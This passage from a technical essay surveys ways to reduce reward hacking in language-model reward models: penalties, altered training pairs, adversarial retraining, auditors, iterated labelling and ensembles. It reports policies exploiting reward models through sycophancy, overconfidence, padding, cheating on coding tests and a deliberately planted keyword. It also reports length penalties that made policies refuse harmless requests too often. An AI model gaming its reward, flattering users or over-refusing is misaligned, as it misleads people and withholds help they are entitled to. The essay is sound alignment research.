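A developer can also constrain a reward model without identifying a specific bias. The Bradley-Terry loss always falls as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. At a gap of 3 points the loss is 0.05, and at 6 points it is 0.002, so training still slightly rewards widening the gap when the pair is already ranked correctly. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces overoptimization mainly to this widening. It reports that the vectors h become very uneven in size. Since the score is w·h plus a constant, an unusually large h can produce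 an extreme score.

Hong and colleagues add a penalty during training when the scores in a batch don't sum to zero. Scores of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 incur no penalty, but changing the 1 to a 9 brings the sum to 8. A 9 balanced by a −9 would still incur no penalty, but they report that the method makes the vectors more even in size.

They tested reward models on familiar and new prompts, with responses from familiar and new language models. The penalty helped in all four combinations. With 8-billion-parameter models, it raised accuracy by more than 5% on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and misleading style. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote responses 40% shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0, and its win rate rose by 7%.

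A 40% drop in length suggests that the penalty weakened a real bias, even though the penalty doesn't target length. But it works on the size of errors, and a small, consistent error is enough for reward hacking. For example, a half-point bonus for confident answers would hardly stand out in a batch.

### Training on altered responses

Projection and score penalties don't change the comparisons, so they can't settle whether people wanted facts or words in the earlier example, where every useful fact took 50 words. To settle it with altered responses, the developer might pad a four-fact answer from 200 to 400 words and label the two versions a tie, then delete two facts while keeping the length the same and label that version worse. A reward for facts matches both labels, while a reward for words matches neither.

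Writing such pairs requires knowing which features to alter. A method called RRM avoids this by pairing prompts with responses written for other prompts. A long, polished answer to the wrong question should lose, so length and polish stop predicting the winner. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which reviews published repairs, reports that a policy trained with RRM's rewards won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 after controlling for length, against 33.5% with ordinary rewards, and wrote shorter answers. But the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. RRM also seems poorly suited to biases that depend on the prompt, such as sycophancy, since a response agrees with the user only when it is paired with that user's prompt.

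CROME, a related method, uses a language model to list the qualities that make an answer good and then change those qualities in responses. Its policy won 59.9% of the same kind of comparison, compared with 52.4% with ordinary rewards. In best-of-n sampling, CROME also increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. Both results come from a single family of policies and have no reported margin of error.

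Balancing the data is simpler, but it can overcorrect. Singhal and colleagues evened out the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in a dataset of web questions. The correlation between length and score went from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. Bu and colleagues trained a policy after balancing the data this way. It won only 25% of its comparisons with the policy trained on the unrepaired reward model and lost 45%, and its answers shrank to 125 tokens (word pieces), from 198 before training. They got better results from a reward model that learns how much length should count for each prompt. The policy trained on that model won 37% and lost 28%, with somewhat shorter answers than the policy trained on the unrepaired model.

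### When one bias replaces another

All of these repairs can weaken a bias. The more serious objection is that weakening one bias may strengthen the effect of another, which is the problem *Reward Bias Substitution* is named after. This could happen because features of responses are correlated, so changing the reward for one also changes how common the others become.

Suppose, for example, that quality q, length l and confidence c are normally distributed under the base policy, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The true reward is q, and the proxy reward is q + 0.5l + 0.5c. Longer answers are somewhat better (correlation 0.3) and much less confident (correlation −0.6), because hedging takes words. Quality and confidence are uncorrelated. Because the features are normally distributed, optimization shifts each one's mean by 1/β times its covariance with the proxy reward.

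At a β of 0.5, the original proxy raises average quality by 2.3, length by 1 and confidence by 0.4. If the developer removes the 0.5l term exactly, length no longer rises, but confidence rises by 1 and quality by only 2. Confidence rises more, even though the reward for it is still 0.5, because long answers tend to hedge and the reward for length had been holding confidence down. If extreme confidence also did harm, as in the earlier example with a penalty of 0.4c², the repair would lower true reward by 0.64 points instead of 0.3.

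*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies repairs by comparing a policy trained on the repaired reward model with one trained on the original. The last column of the table gives the correlations that would produce each outcome in the example.

| Outcome | True reward | Other biased features | How length correlates in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change | Negatively with quality, not with confidence |
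| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes | Negatively with quality, and with confidence |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes | Positively or not at all with quality, and with confidence |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change | Positively with quality, not with confidence |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change | With neither |

The same repair to the same reward model can therefore succeed with one base policy and fail with another. The outcome can also depend on the responses used to estimate the bias. In one simulation, where the reward varied nonlinearly with the feature, the researchers changed only the average feature value of those responses, from 1.5 standard deviations below the base policy's average to exactly that average. This changed the estimated coefficient from −1.4 to 1.0 and the outcome from contaminated success to harmful substitution.

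The names of the outcomes are somewhat misleading, because a change in another biased feature counts in either direction. If a repair for length also made the policy less sycophantic, the result would be a contaminated success at best. In one simulated case of harmful substitution, the true reward fell, but the second biased feature became less common after the repair, so no other bias had replaced the first. Showing that one bias has replaced another requires evidence that the other feature moved in the direction the reward model favors.

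### The length-penalty experiment

The main experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models whose biases *One Bias After Another* measured. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions. The training method was GRPO, which draws a group of responses to each prompt, here four, and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. To counter length bias, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the score:

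$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, starting from different random seeds. Each run took 600 steps, with a β of 0.02 and responses of at most 256 tokens.

They then measured the length of the policies' responses to new prompts and gave the policies 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also gave them 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which required the policies to write their own answers and state the probability that each was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked those answers. To measure sycophancy, the researchers challenged the policies' answers and counted how often a policy abandoned a correct one.

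| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

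The penalty shortened the responses, and MMLU accuracy held steady. But at the stronger setting, the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly while stating more confidence. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.25 to 0.41. Stated confidence also became less useful for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Training without the penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible. Sycophancy showed no significant change.

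The researchers classify the result as harmful substitution, with optimization moving from length to confidence. This is consistent with the rise in confidence and with other studies finding that reward models score confident answers higher. But confidence rose by only 4 percentage points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new gap between them comes from lost accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that optimizing for confidence caused that loss. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on stated confidence after the penalty, or whether the policies had started refusing to answer. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

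### Was the penalty too strong?

One objection is that a careful developer would never have used this penalty. At λ = 8, an answer that is 100 tokens longer loses 8 points. If scores are read literally on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would have to prefer the longer answer by odds of about 3,000 to 1 to offset that loss. The researchers set λ by hand, whereas projection would have estimated the length bias and subtracted only that much.

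There was also little to correct, since training without a penalty lengthened responses by just 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have hidden a stronger tendency. The weaker penalty more than reversed that increase, and its effect on accuracy was within the margin of error. Only the setting that pushed responses well below their original length did clear harm. The researchers think four seeds were too few to detect a real effect at λ = 4. That is possible, but the data are about as consistent with a moderate penalty being harmless.

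To check whether the repair is too strong, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends applying it at several fractions of its full strength and seeing whether any of them beats the original reward model. If one does, the full repair was merely too strong, but if none does, the repair removed something useful. The experiment tested two penalty settings, neither of which improved accuracy, but it did not test weaker ones.

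The objection limits what we can conclude from the experiment about well-tuned repairs, but the hidden damage still matters. A developer who checked only response length and MMLU would have seen complete success at λ = 8. Penalties of this form are also used in practice. When Miao and colleagues applied such a penalty to three other language models, with a different reward model, quality still declined late in training, this time because the policies became overcautious and refused too much. They showed this through examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalized policy.

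It is hard to predict which feature a repair will affect. Among 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had behaved badly in a personal conflict, those that endorsed the behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for model and prompt. That suggests a length penalty could encourage sycophancy. But Beigi and colleagues found that training a policy to exploit either sycophancy or a bias toward long answers increased both, which suggests a length penalty could reduce sycophancy. A separate audit of the reward model in the experiment tested 17 attributes and found 10 that it rewarded but a strong language model judged to make responses worse, including triple spaces between words and made-up supporting details.

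### The survey of published repairs

The researchers reviewed 30 works on reducing bias in reward models or in preference training to see whether published repairs had avoided substitution. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the repair's effect on the true reward. None of the 30 reported the evidence needed to certify a success or measured the trained policies' confidence.

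This is strong evidence that repairs are not tested enough, but weak evidence that they fail. A method whose effect on confidence was never measured may not have changed it. For two of the five works with a decline, the evidence comes from the survey's own re-tests, in which other reward models improved under both methods. One of the two is *One Bias After Another*, which shares three authors with the survey, so those researchers reported a decline for their own method. Another of the five, a length penalty for direct preference optimization by Park and colleagues, cut the win rate on summaries from about 56% to 45% at one value of β. Park and colleagues call the drop statistically insignificant, while the survey counts it as significant.

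Certification is also very demanding, because the developer must list the features that shouldn't matter, measure all of them in the trained policy and find no change beyond the margin of error. Even then, the certificate would cover only the listed features. *BIASREDUCER*, which is not among the 30 works, comes fairly close to this kind of evidence. It reports improved or stable quality in trained policies and measures verbosity and sycophancy separately. Measuring stated confidence and factual accuracy as well would take little extra work and would test the method for the failure seen in the length-penalty experiment.

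### A bias that comes with quality

A bias is hardest to repair when it almost always appears together with true quality. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built such a case on purpose. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, so that prompts containing "can you" produced helpful responses with the word "AI" and poor responses without it about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's responses to 5,120 prompts, and they paired the top-ranked response to each prompt with the lowest-ranked one. Only the preferred response contained "AI" in 41% of these pairs, and only the rejected response did in 0.12%.

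Given two versions of a response with similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79% of the time. But an ordinary reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the version with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Optimizing the language model against this reward model raised the share of responses containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

The training was repeated with three reward models built for robustness. InfoRM compresses its internal representation to discard irrelevant features, WARM averages the weights of several reward models into a single network, and RRM trains with responses to other prompts. All three gave higher scores to responses with the keyword. With WARM, the keyword again appeared in 100% of responses, and the policy beat its starting version more than 90% of the time. RRM and InfoRM weakened the preference for the keyword, but they also weakened the preference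 for quality. The keyword appeared in at most 67% of responses with RRM and 59% with InfoRM, while the policies' win rates reached only 70% and 64%.

The set-up is highly artificial, since a developer would not normally train a model to attach a keyword to its good answers, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether anything similar arises in ordinary training. Repairing the reward model also could not prevent some of the increase, because the policy's better answers contained the keyword. For this reason, four outside reward models made "AI" more common in best-of-n sampling even though they preferred responses without it in matched pairs.

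Milder versions had weaker effects. When the responses with "AI" were only slightly better, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When responses with and without "AI" were about equally good, the share didn't rise. Training two models without the planted link against a reward model fitted to the tampered comparisons raised the share from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. But in another test, mixing just 5% tampered pairs into an ordinary dataset was enough to amplify the keyword about as much as the fully tampered data did.

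The case where both kinds of response were equally good also suggests a remedy. Training a reward model on good answers without the word "AI" and poor answers with it would let it distinguish quality from the presence of that word, just as padded answers let it distinguish facts from length. But someone would first have to suspect that the word was influencing the scores, and in ordinary preference data the misleading feature could be anything.

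## Retraining a reward model on the exploits that a policy finds

Developers can use a policy to find the features that mislead a reward model instead of guessing them. They optimize the policy against the reward model, collect bad responses that score highly, add them to the training data as rejected responses, and retrain. Then they repeat the process on the new model. The fourth premise, that robustness training leaves some bias, is harder to defend against this method because developers can continue it for as long as they keep finding exploits.

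### Why the rounds might or might not converge

The loop will converge if a reward model has only a few errors worth exploiting and each round removes some of them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, but for simulated decision tasks, not language models. In one of their examples, a reward for high average speed leads self-driving cars to block highway on-ramps. Their method trains a policy on the flawed reward, collects preferences between its behavior and that of a reference policy, learns a correction to add to the reward, and repeats. It needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

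They also prove a guarantee for a variant of the method. If there are finitely many situations and actions, and the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, the average shortfall from the best possible reward shrinks toward zero as the number of rounds grows, because every comparison helps to estimate the same few weights. Nobody has a list of features whose weighted sum gives the quality of text, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to language models.

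The earlier example with quality and confidence can be extended to show how the number and size of the biases affect the true reward. Suppose there are several independent features like confidence. Each lowers the true reward by 0.4 times its square, and the reward model gives feature i a bonus of $b_i$ per unit. If B is the sum of the squared biases $b_i^2$, the gain in true reward is $t - 0.4Bt^2$, which is at most 1/(1.6B). The table compares a reward model that has three biases (0.5, 0.3 and 0.1) with one that has a single bias of 0.5 and 99 biases of 0.05.

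| Biases repaired, largest first | Highest gain, three biases | Highest gain, 100 biases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 2.53 |
| 2 | 62.5 | 2.55 |
| 3 | No limit | 2.58 |

With three biases, the loop finishes in three rounds. With one large bias and 99 small ones, the first repair doubles the possible gain and each of the next few adds about 1%. The small biases together do as much harm as the large one, but each is harder to find. At t = 5, a bias of 0.5 moves its feature by 2.5 standard deviations, which anyone reading the responses would notice, while a bias of 0.05 moves its feature by only 0.25.

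The example also assumes that each repair works perfectly and has no side effects. In practice, retraining may leave part of a bias in place, overcorrect it, or shift optimization to another bias.

### A repair that failed

Baldo and colleagues tried one round of retraining on a counseling task. They had first trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps against a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences. In a separate run, they trained the policy to write short stories, using a reward model based on people's preferences between stories. They estimated the true reward with two outside benchmarks. In MindEval, one language model plays a patient in 50 conversations and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a language model scores 96 stories, and the result is on a scale from 0 to 100.

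In both runs the reward model's scores kept rising while the benchmark scores peaked and then fell. MindEval fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37 at the end, and the story benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. The share of counseling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model doesn't score. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum where the story prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

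About half of the decline in the counseling score came from one of MindEval's five criteria, which covers whether replies sound natural and avoid stock phrases. The score on that criterion fell from 3.29 at the peak to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

To repair the reward model, they used a list of 20 bad habits that a language model had found in the policy's replies during training. They built about 15,000 new pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply had none of the habits and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected reply had at least one habit. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original ones and retrained the reward model. Its test set accuracy rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a policy on the new reward model, the policy's MindEval score again rose and then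 fell, while its score from the reward model kept rising.

Baldo and colleagues describe the exploits of the new model as mostly different from the old ones. One new habit, ending a conversation with a curt "Night," looks like overcorrection, since most of the habits on the first list were forms of padding. But by their descriptions, at least six of the 15 habits in the second run closely match earlier ones, such as asking several questions at once, repeating the patient's words before a question, and offering a menu of options. The retraining therefore failed partly because it didn't remove the biases it targeted, and not only because new ones appeared.

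The way they built the pairs may explain some of this. No psychologist judged the new pairs, and the old reward model helped to choose the preferred replies, so any bias missing from the list could pass into the new data. They also tried only one round, and only in counseling. The experiment is good evidence that one round of retraining without new human judgments is not enough, but it can't show what several rounds with them would do.

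### Penalties written during training

The alternative that Baldo and colleagues propose, called Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores. It looks for bad habits in the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, and it may add one new penalty, a short description of a habit. A smaller language model then checks every response against all the active penalties, and the policy receives

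$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers})$$

Penalties for opening with filler and asking three questions at once lower a counseling reply's score from 1.4 to 0.4, so a plain reply that scores 0.9 now beats it. A penalty expires once no sampled response triggers it.

| Training reward | MindEval, peak | MindEval, final | Stories, peak | Stories, final |
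|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The final policies trained with penalties outperformed even the best policies from ordinary training. Their performance still fell from its peak, so Dynalize slowed the decline without stopping it. Dynalize also penalizes a habit only after it has spread. Responses opening with "Okay" became more common just as fast as before until a penalty covered them, and the most common habits persisted at low rates until the end of training.

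The language model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmark, which could have favored the method. Two other language models rated the same counseling conversations, and their ratings showed gaps at least as large, although such judges are imperfect measures of quality. The result also calls for caution because about half of the improvement came from MindEval's naturalness criterion, which marks down formulaic openers and templated structure, and the instructions for writing penalties already list both as typical exploits.

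Baldo and colleagues also tested whether giving the reward model a longer conversation would help. The policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient, so the reward model's input showed when the policy had already opened a reply with "Okay". Reward hacking still occurred, with some of the same habits. Penalties helped here too, and also when they trained the policy against the retrained reward model.

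### Attacks that stopped working

Adversarial training, in which developers build an attacker to search for a reward model's errors, has had better results. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) uses a second reward model to guide the attacker. The attacker's reward is the score from the target, the reward model being attacked, minus 8 to 12 times the second model's score, as long as the target scores the response above the base policy's average for that prompt. This favors responses that the target rates highly and the second model rates very poorly.

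Human judges confirmed that the attack worked on 100% of sampled prompts against a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, 83% against a 70-billion-parameter Nvidia model, and 79% against a 340-billion-parameter Nvidia model. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt. The smaller Nvidia model rewarded gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the larger one rewarded missing punctuation.

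They then repaired a reward model with 8 billion parameters. In each round they added about 1,000 training pairs in which an ordinary response was preferred to the attacker's, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained on the repaired model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary training. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, and the whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

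After two rounds, either no exploits were left or the attacker couldn't find the remaining ones. The second explanation is quite likely, because the attacker looks for disagreement between two reward models and misses any error they share. In a test with a gold reward model, Bukharin and colleagues found that this disagreement correlated strongly with low quality among the attacker's responses (−0.70 with quality) but hardly at all among ordinary ones (−0.05). The method is therefore suited to finding absurd responses like gibberish, but two reward models trained on similar preferences could easily both give high scores to a polished counseling reply that opens with "Okay".

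Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested this method against two of their own. They trained an attacker to get high scores while evading an "auditor", a small network that reads the reward model's internal representation of a response and estimates the probability that it is genuinely good. One repair retrained the reward model once on the attacker's responses. The other kept the reward model and multiplied its score by a power of the auditor's estimate, so that suspicious responses earned almost nothing. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

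| Training reward | Gives in to user on correct answers | Average length (tokens) | Cheats on coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the attacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original with auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

One round of retraining undid 73% of the rise in sycophancy, 79% of the rise in length and 46% of the rise in cheating. Beigi and colleagues call retraining a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, and attribute the auditor's advantage to its constant presence during training. But the auditor doesn't learn during that stage either, so it can't adapt to the policy. Its advantage more likely comes from using information that the score leaves out. Among high-scoring responses, the reward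 model gave good ones and exploits nearly the same average score (0.91 and 0.89), while the auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits.

Their results also give some reason to expect repeated retraining to converge. An attacker trained only to cheat on code also became more sycophantic (its rate rose from 36% to 59%), which suggests that different exploits have something in common. Repairs also carried over to other exploits. An auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, though it reduced cheating on code only from 61% to 48%. If repairs generalize like this, developers will need fewer rounds of retraining than there are exploits.

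### Where the new labels come from

The new pairs in these repairs came from automatic rules about which response must be worse. Collecting new judgments on the current policy's responses is more expensive but doesn't require such rules. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labeled the pairs, and they trained a new proxy reward model on the labeled pairs. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

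The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round. The first-round policy's gold reward collapsed, turning negative beyond about 200 nats of KL divergence, while the fourth-round policies kept a positive gold reward at the same distance. Training each proxy on all the comparisons so far worked best, partly because it used more data. But training on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also greatly improved on the first round, so the freshness of the data helped too.

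A better reward model can't easily undo what a policy has already learned from a worse one, so Wolf and colleagues found it most reliable to restart from the base policy in every round. When they instead continued from the previous round's policy, it never recovered from its early overoptimization, and its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds.

Improvement slowed after three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design tested. The labels matched the gold reward exactly, so rater mistakes can't explain what remained. Larger proxies or more comparisons might have reduced it further, and four rounds are too few to tell whether it would eventually disappear.

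Some developers update the reward model at every training step instead of in separate rounds. Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, did this for mathematics problems, where a program can check answers. The program accepts only 63% of right answers because it fails to recognize many formats, but 96% of the answers it accepts are right. At each step, the researchers took a response that the program had accepted, had a language model rewrite it to reach a wrong answer, and trained the reward model to score the original higher than the rewrite.

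A Llama model with 1 billion parameters started with an average accuracy of 38.5% on five mathematics tests. Training on a fixed reward model cut that to 24.8%, while training on the continually updated one raised it to 42.7%. In a similar run with a Qwen model, the fixed reward model's scores jumped to nearly the maximum at about the point where accuracy collapsed, while the updated model's scores stayed around the middle of the range. This is strong evidence that updating can prevent severe reward hacking. But the Llama model reached 42.2% with the checking program alone as the reward, so the updated reward model added only half a point, and most open-ended tasks have no such program.

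Without an outside source of labels, the reward model has to learn from its own scores. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) train the reward model to widen the gap between the responses it scores highest and lowest for each prompt. They also give it the policy's internal representations as input, which change as the policy learns. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the reward model's accuracy on human preferences rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, and the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 34.5%.

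Those are real improvements, and most of the gain in win rate disappeared when the reward model learned from its own scores without the policy's representations. However, the labels can't correct a bias that already determines which response scores highest. If a confident wrong answer scores highest and a hedged correct one lowest, the update strengthens the preference for confidence. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports from other work that rewards a model generates for itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that external human preference data remain necessary. It also warns that a policy and a reward model that adapt to each other may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect.

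### Whether a changing reward model is still a single one

The claim about a single reward model applies to both Bukharin and colleagues' method and the auditor. Bukharin and colleagues finish repairing the reward model before they train a policy on it. That policy trains against one fixed model, however many rounds of repair came before, so a model that withstood every possible attack would refute the claim. The auditor's estimate and the original score combine into one number for each response, and neither network changes while the policy trains, so the two networks together act as one reward model.

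In *Cooper*, the same response can score 0.9 early in training and 0.3 later, after an update to the reward model has closed the exploit. The derivation of the optimal policy assumes a fixed reward, so it applies to each version of the reward model separately, not to the whole run. A policy may therefore avoid reward hacking even if every version it trained on was exploitable, because no version lasted long enough for the policy to exploit it fully. Dynalize relies on the same effect, but its reward comes from a reward model and two other language models, a combination that is hard to call a single reward model.

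Success with a reward model that is updated during training therefore doesn't refute the claim about a fixed one, although that success may matter more to a developer who can keep updating the model. The updates also may not produce a better reward model. In *Cooper*, the reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed within half a point of 89.7% throughout training. A new policy trained on a frozen copy of the final version might well find something to exploit.

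## Whether several reward models escape the argument

Instead of changing a reward model during training, a developer can train several at the start, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. If one member overrates a response and the others don't, the combined score is closer to the truth. Ensembles reduce reward hacking in many experiments, but the number of models can't be the reason, although the word "single" in the claim suggests that using several would solve the problem.

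### Several models, one score

Suppose five reward models score a response 1.4, 0.9, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.0, and training uses their average, 1.0. The average is itself a reward model, because it takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. A developer could even build it as one large network by placing the five networks side by side and adding a last layer that averages their outputs. Any other fixed rule for combining the scores, such as taking the lowest, also produces a single reward model. So the derivation of the optimal policy still applies, with the error of the combined score in place of one model's error.

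If an ensemble of reward models eliminated reward hacking, joining its members into one network would produce a single reward model that eliminated it. So if no single reward model can eliminate reward hacking, an ensemble can't either.

An ensemble can still be much better than its members, depending mainly on whether their errors are independent. Disagreement among the members can also be a warning, and a member that uses a different source of evidence can reveal errors that the others share.

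### How many independent models an ensemble is worth

Split each member's error on a response into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. Averaging J members leaves c as it was and shrinks the variance of the rest to Var(u)/J. If each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, then c has a variance of r and u has a variance of 1 − r. The average error therefore has a variance of r + (1 − r)/J. With uncorrelated errors it would be 1/J, so the ensemble is worth

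$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\,r}$$

independent models. The formula comes from survey statistics, and it also underlies the earlier example of raters who work in groups.

Ten reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to 2. The last column of the table shows how much the models disagree, measured as the average squared distance between their scores and the mean score.

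| Error correlation r | Worth of 10 models | Worth of infinitely many | Variance of the average error, 10 models | Disagreement, 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this to best-of-n. If the average error is light-tailed with variance v, the selected response's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v ln n) on average, apart from any offset that is the same for all responses to the prompt. For the best of 1,000 responses, the limit is 3.7 points with one model. With models correlated at 0.5, it is 2.8 for ten models and 2.6 for infinitely many. Ten independent models would lower it to 1.2. In the paper's simulations, the actual excess was at most 56% of the limit.

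Averaging reward models reduces bias only to the extent that their biases point in different directions. In the earlier example with quality and confidence, the reward model gave a bonus of 0.5 per unit of confidence, and the highest possible gain in true reward was 2.5 points. Averaging four models that all give this bonus changes neither number. If three give the bonus and the fourth subtracts 0.5 per unit instead, the average bias falls to 0.25 and the highest possible gain rises to 10 points.

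Measurements suggest that language models tend to make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had also judged. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Infinitely many such models would be equivalent to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

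The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best single model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Better methods of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the vote's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the models' errors were independent. On RewardBench, where the task is to pick the better of two responses, as a reward model does, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.0 independent models.

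The choice of test items may account for some of the correlation. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree and counted the majority's answer as correct. If all nine models gave an ambiguous sentence the same defensible minority reading, they would all be marked wrong. But item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained at most about a third of the accuracy lost to correlated errors. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8, so people's errors are also correlated, though less strongly than the models'.

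### What a growing ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes and colleagues treat the members of an ensemble as independent draws from a distribution of possible reward models, such as those that one dataset yields with different random seeds. They prove that if all scores lie within fixed limits, the true reward of a policy trained on the ensemble's average score approaches that of a policy trained on the distribution's average reward model as the ensemble grows. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so four times as many members halve it.

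If the average reward model equals the true reward, the policy approaches the best one possible as the ensemble grows. Monteiro Paes and colleagues present this result as a theoretical justification for ensembles, but its condition rules out the systematic bias that the first premise asserts. Suppose a reward model gives confident answers a bonus of between 0.3 and 0.7 points, depending on the seed, with an average of 0.5. A policy trained on an enormous ensemble will then exploit a bonus of 0.5. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also point out that averaging does not remove shared bias. The members can be independent draws and still share a bias, because only their seeds are independent and they all learn from the same data.

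The theorem also doesn't show how many members are enough. The bound on the gap includes a constant that can grow exponentially with 1/β. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, the constant may be as large as five billion when β is 0.1.

### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

A developer can also distrust responses on which the members disagree, as well as averaging their scores. This catches errors that one or a few members make, but not a shared error, which raises every member's score by the same amount and so leaves their disagreement unchanged. In the table above, the ten models with a correlation of 0.9 disagree least and might therefore look the most reliable. Yet the variance of their average error is nine times that of ten independent models.

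Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can find the shared error. Suppose five reward models all give a confident answer 2 points. The answer may deserve 2 points, or it may deserve 0 and all five may overrate it. The scores are the same in both cases, so anything a developer calculates from them is also the same. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs an outside measure of quality or a further assumption. For example, if the developer assumes that padding never improves an answer, a higher score for the padded version must be an error.

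Disagreement between reward models becomes less useful when a policy is optimized against their average. Averaging removes most of the error that differs between models, so the errors the policy can still exploit are mostly shared ones, which disagreement cannot show. For ten models whose errors are normally distributed with variance 1 and pairwise correlation 0.5, the average's error has variance 0.55, of which shared error contributes 0.50. If the average overrates a response by 2 points, about 1.8 of them come from shared error on average, compared with 1 point when a single model of the same kind overrates a response by 2.

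### Tests with simulated preferences

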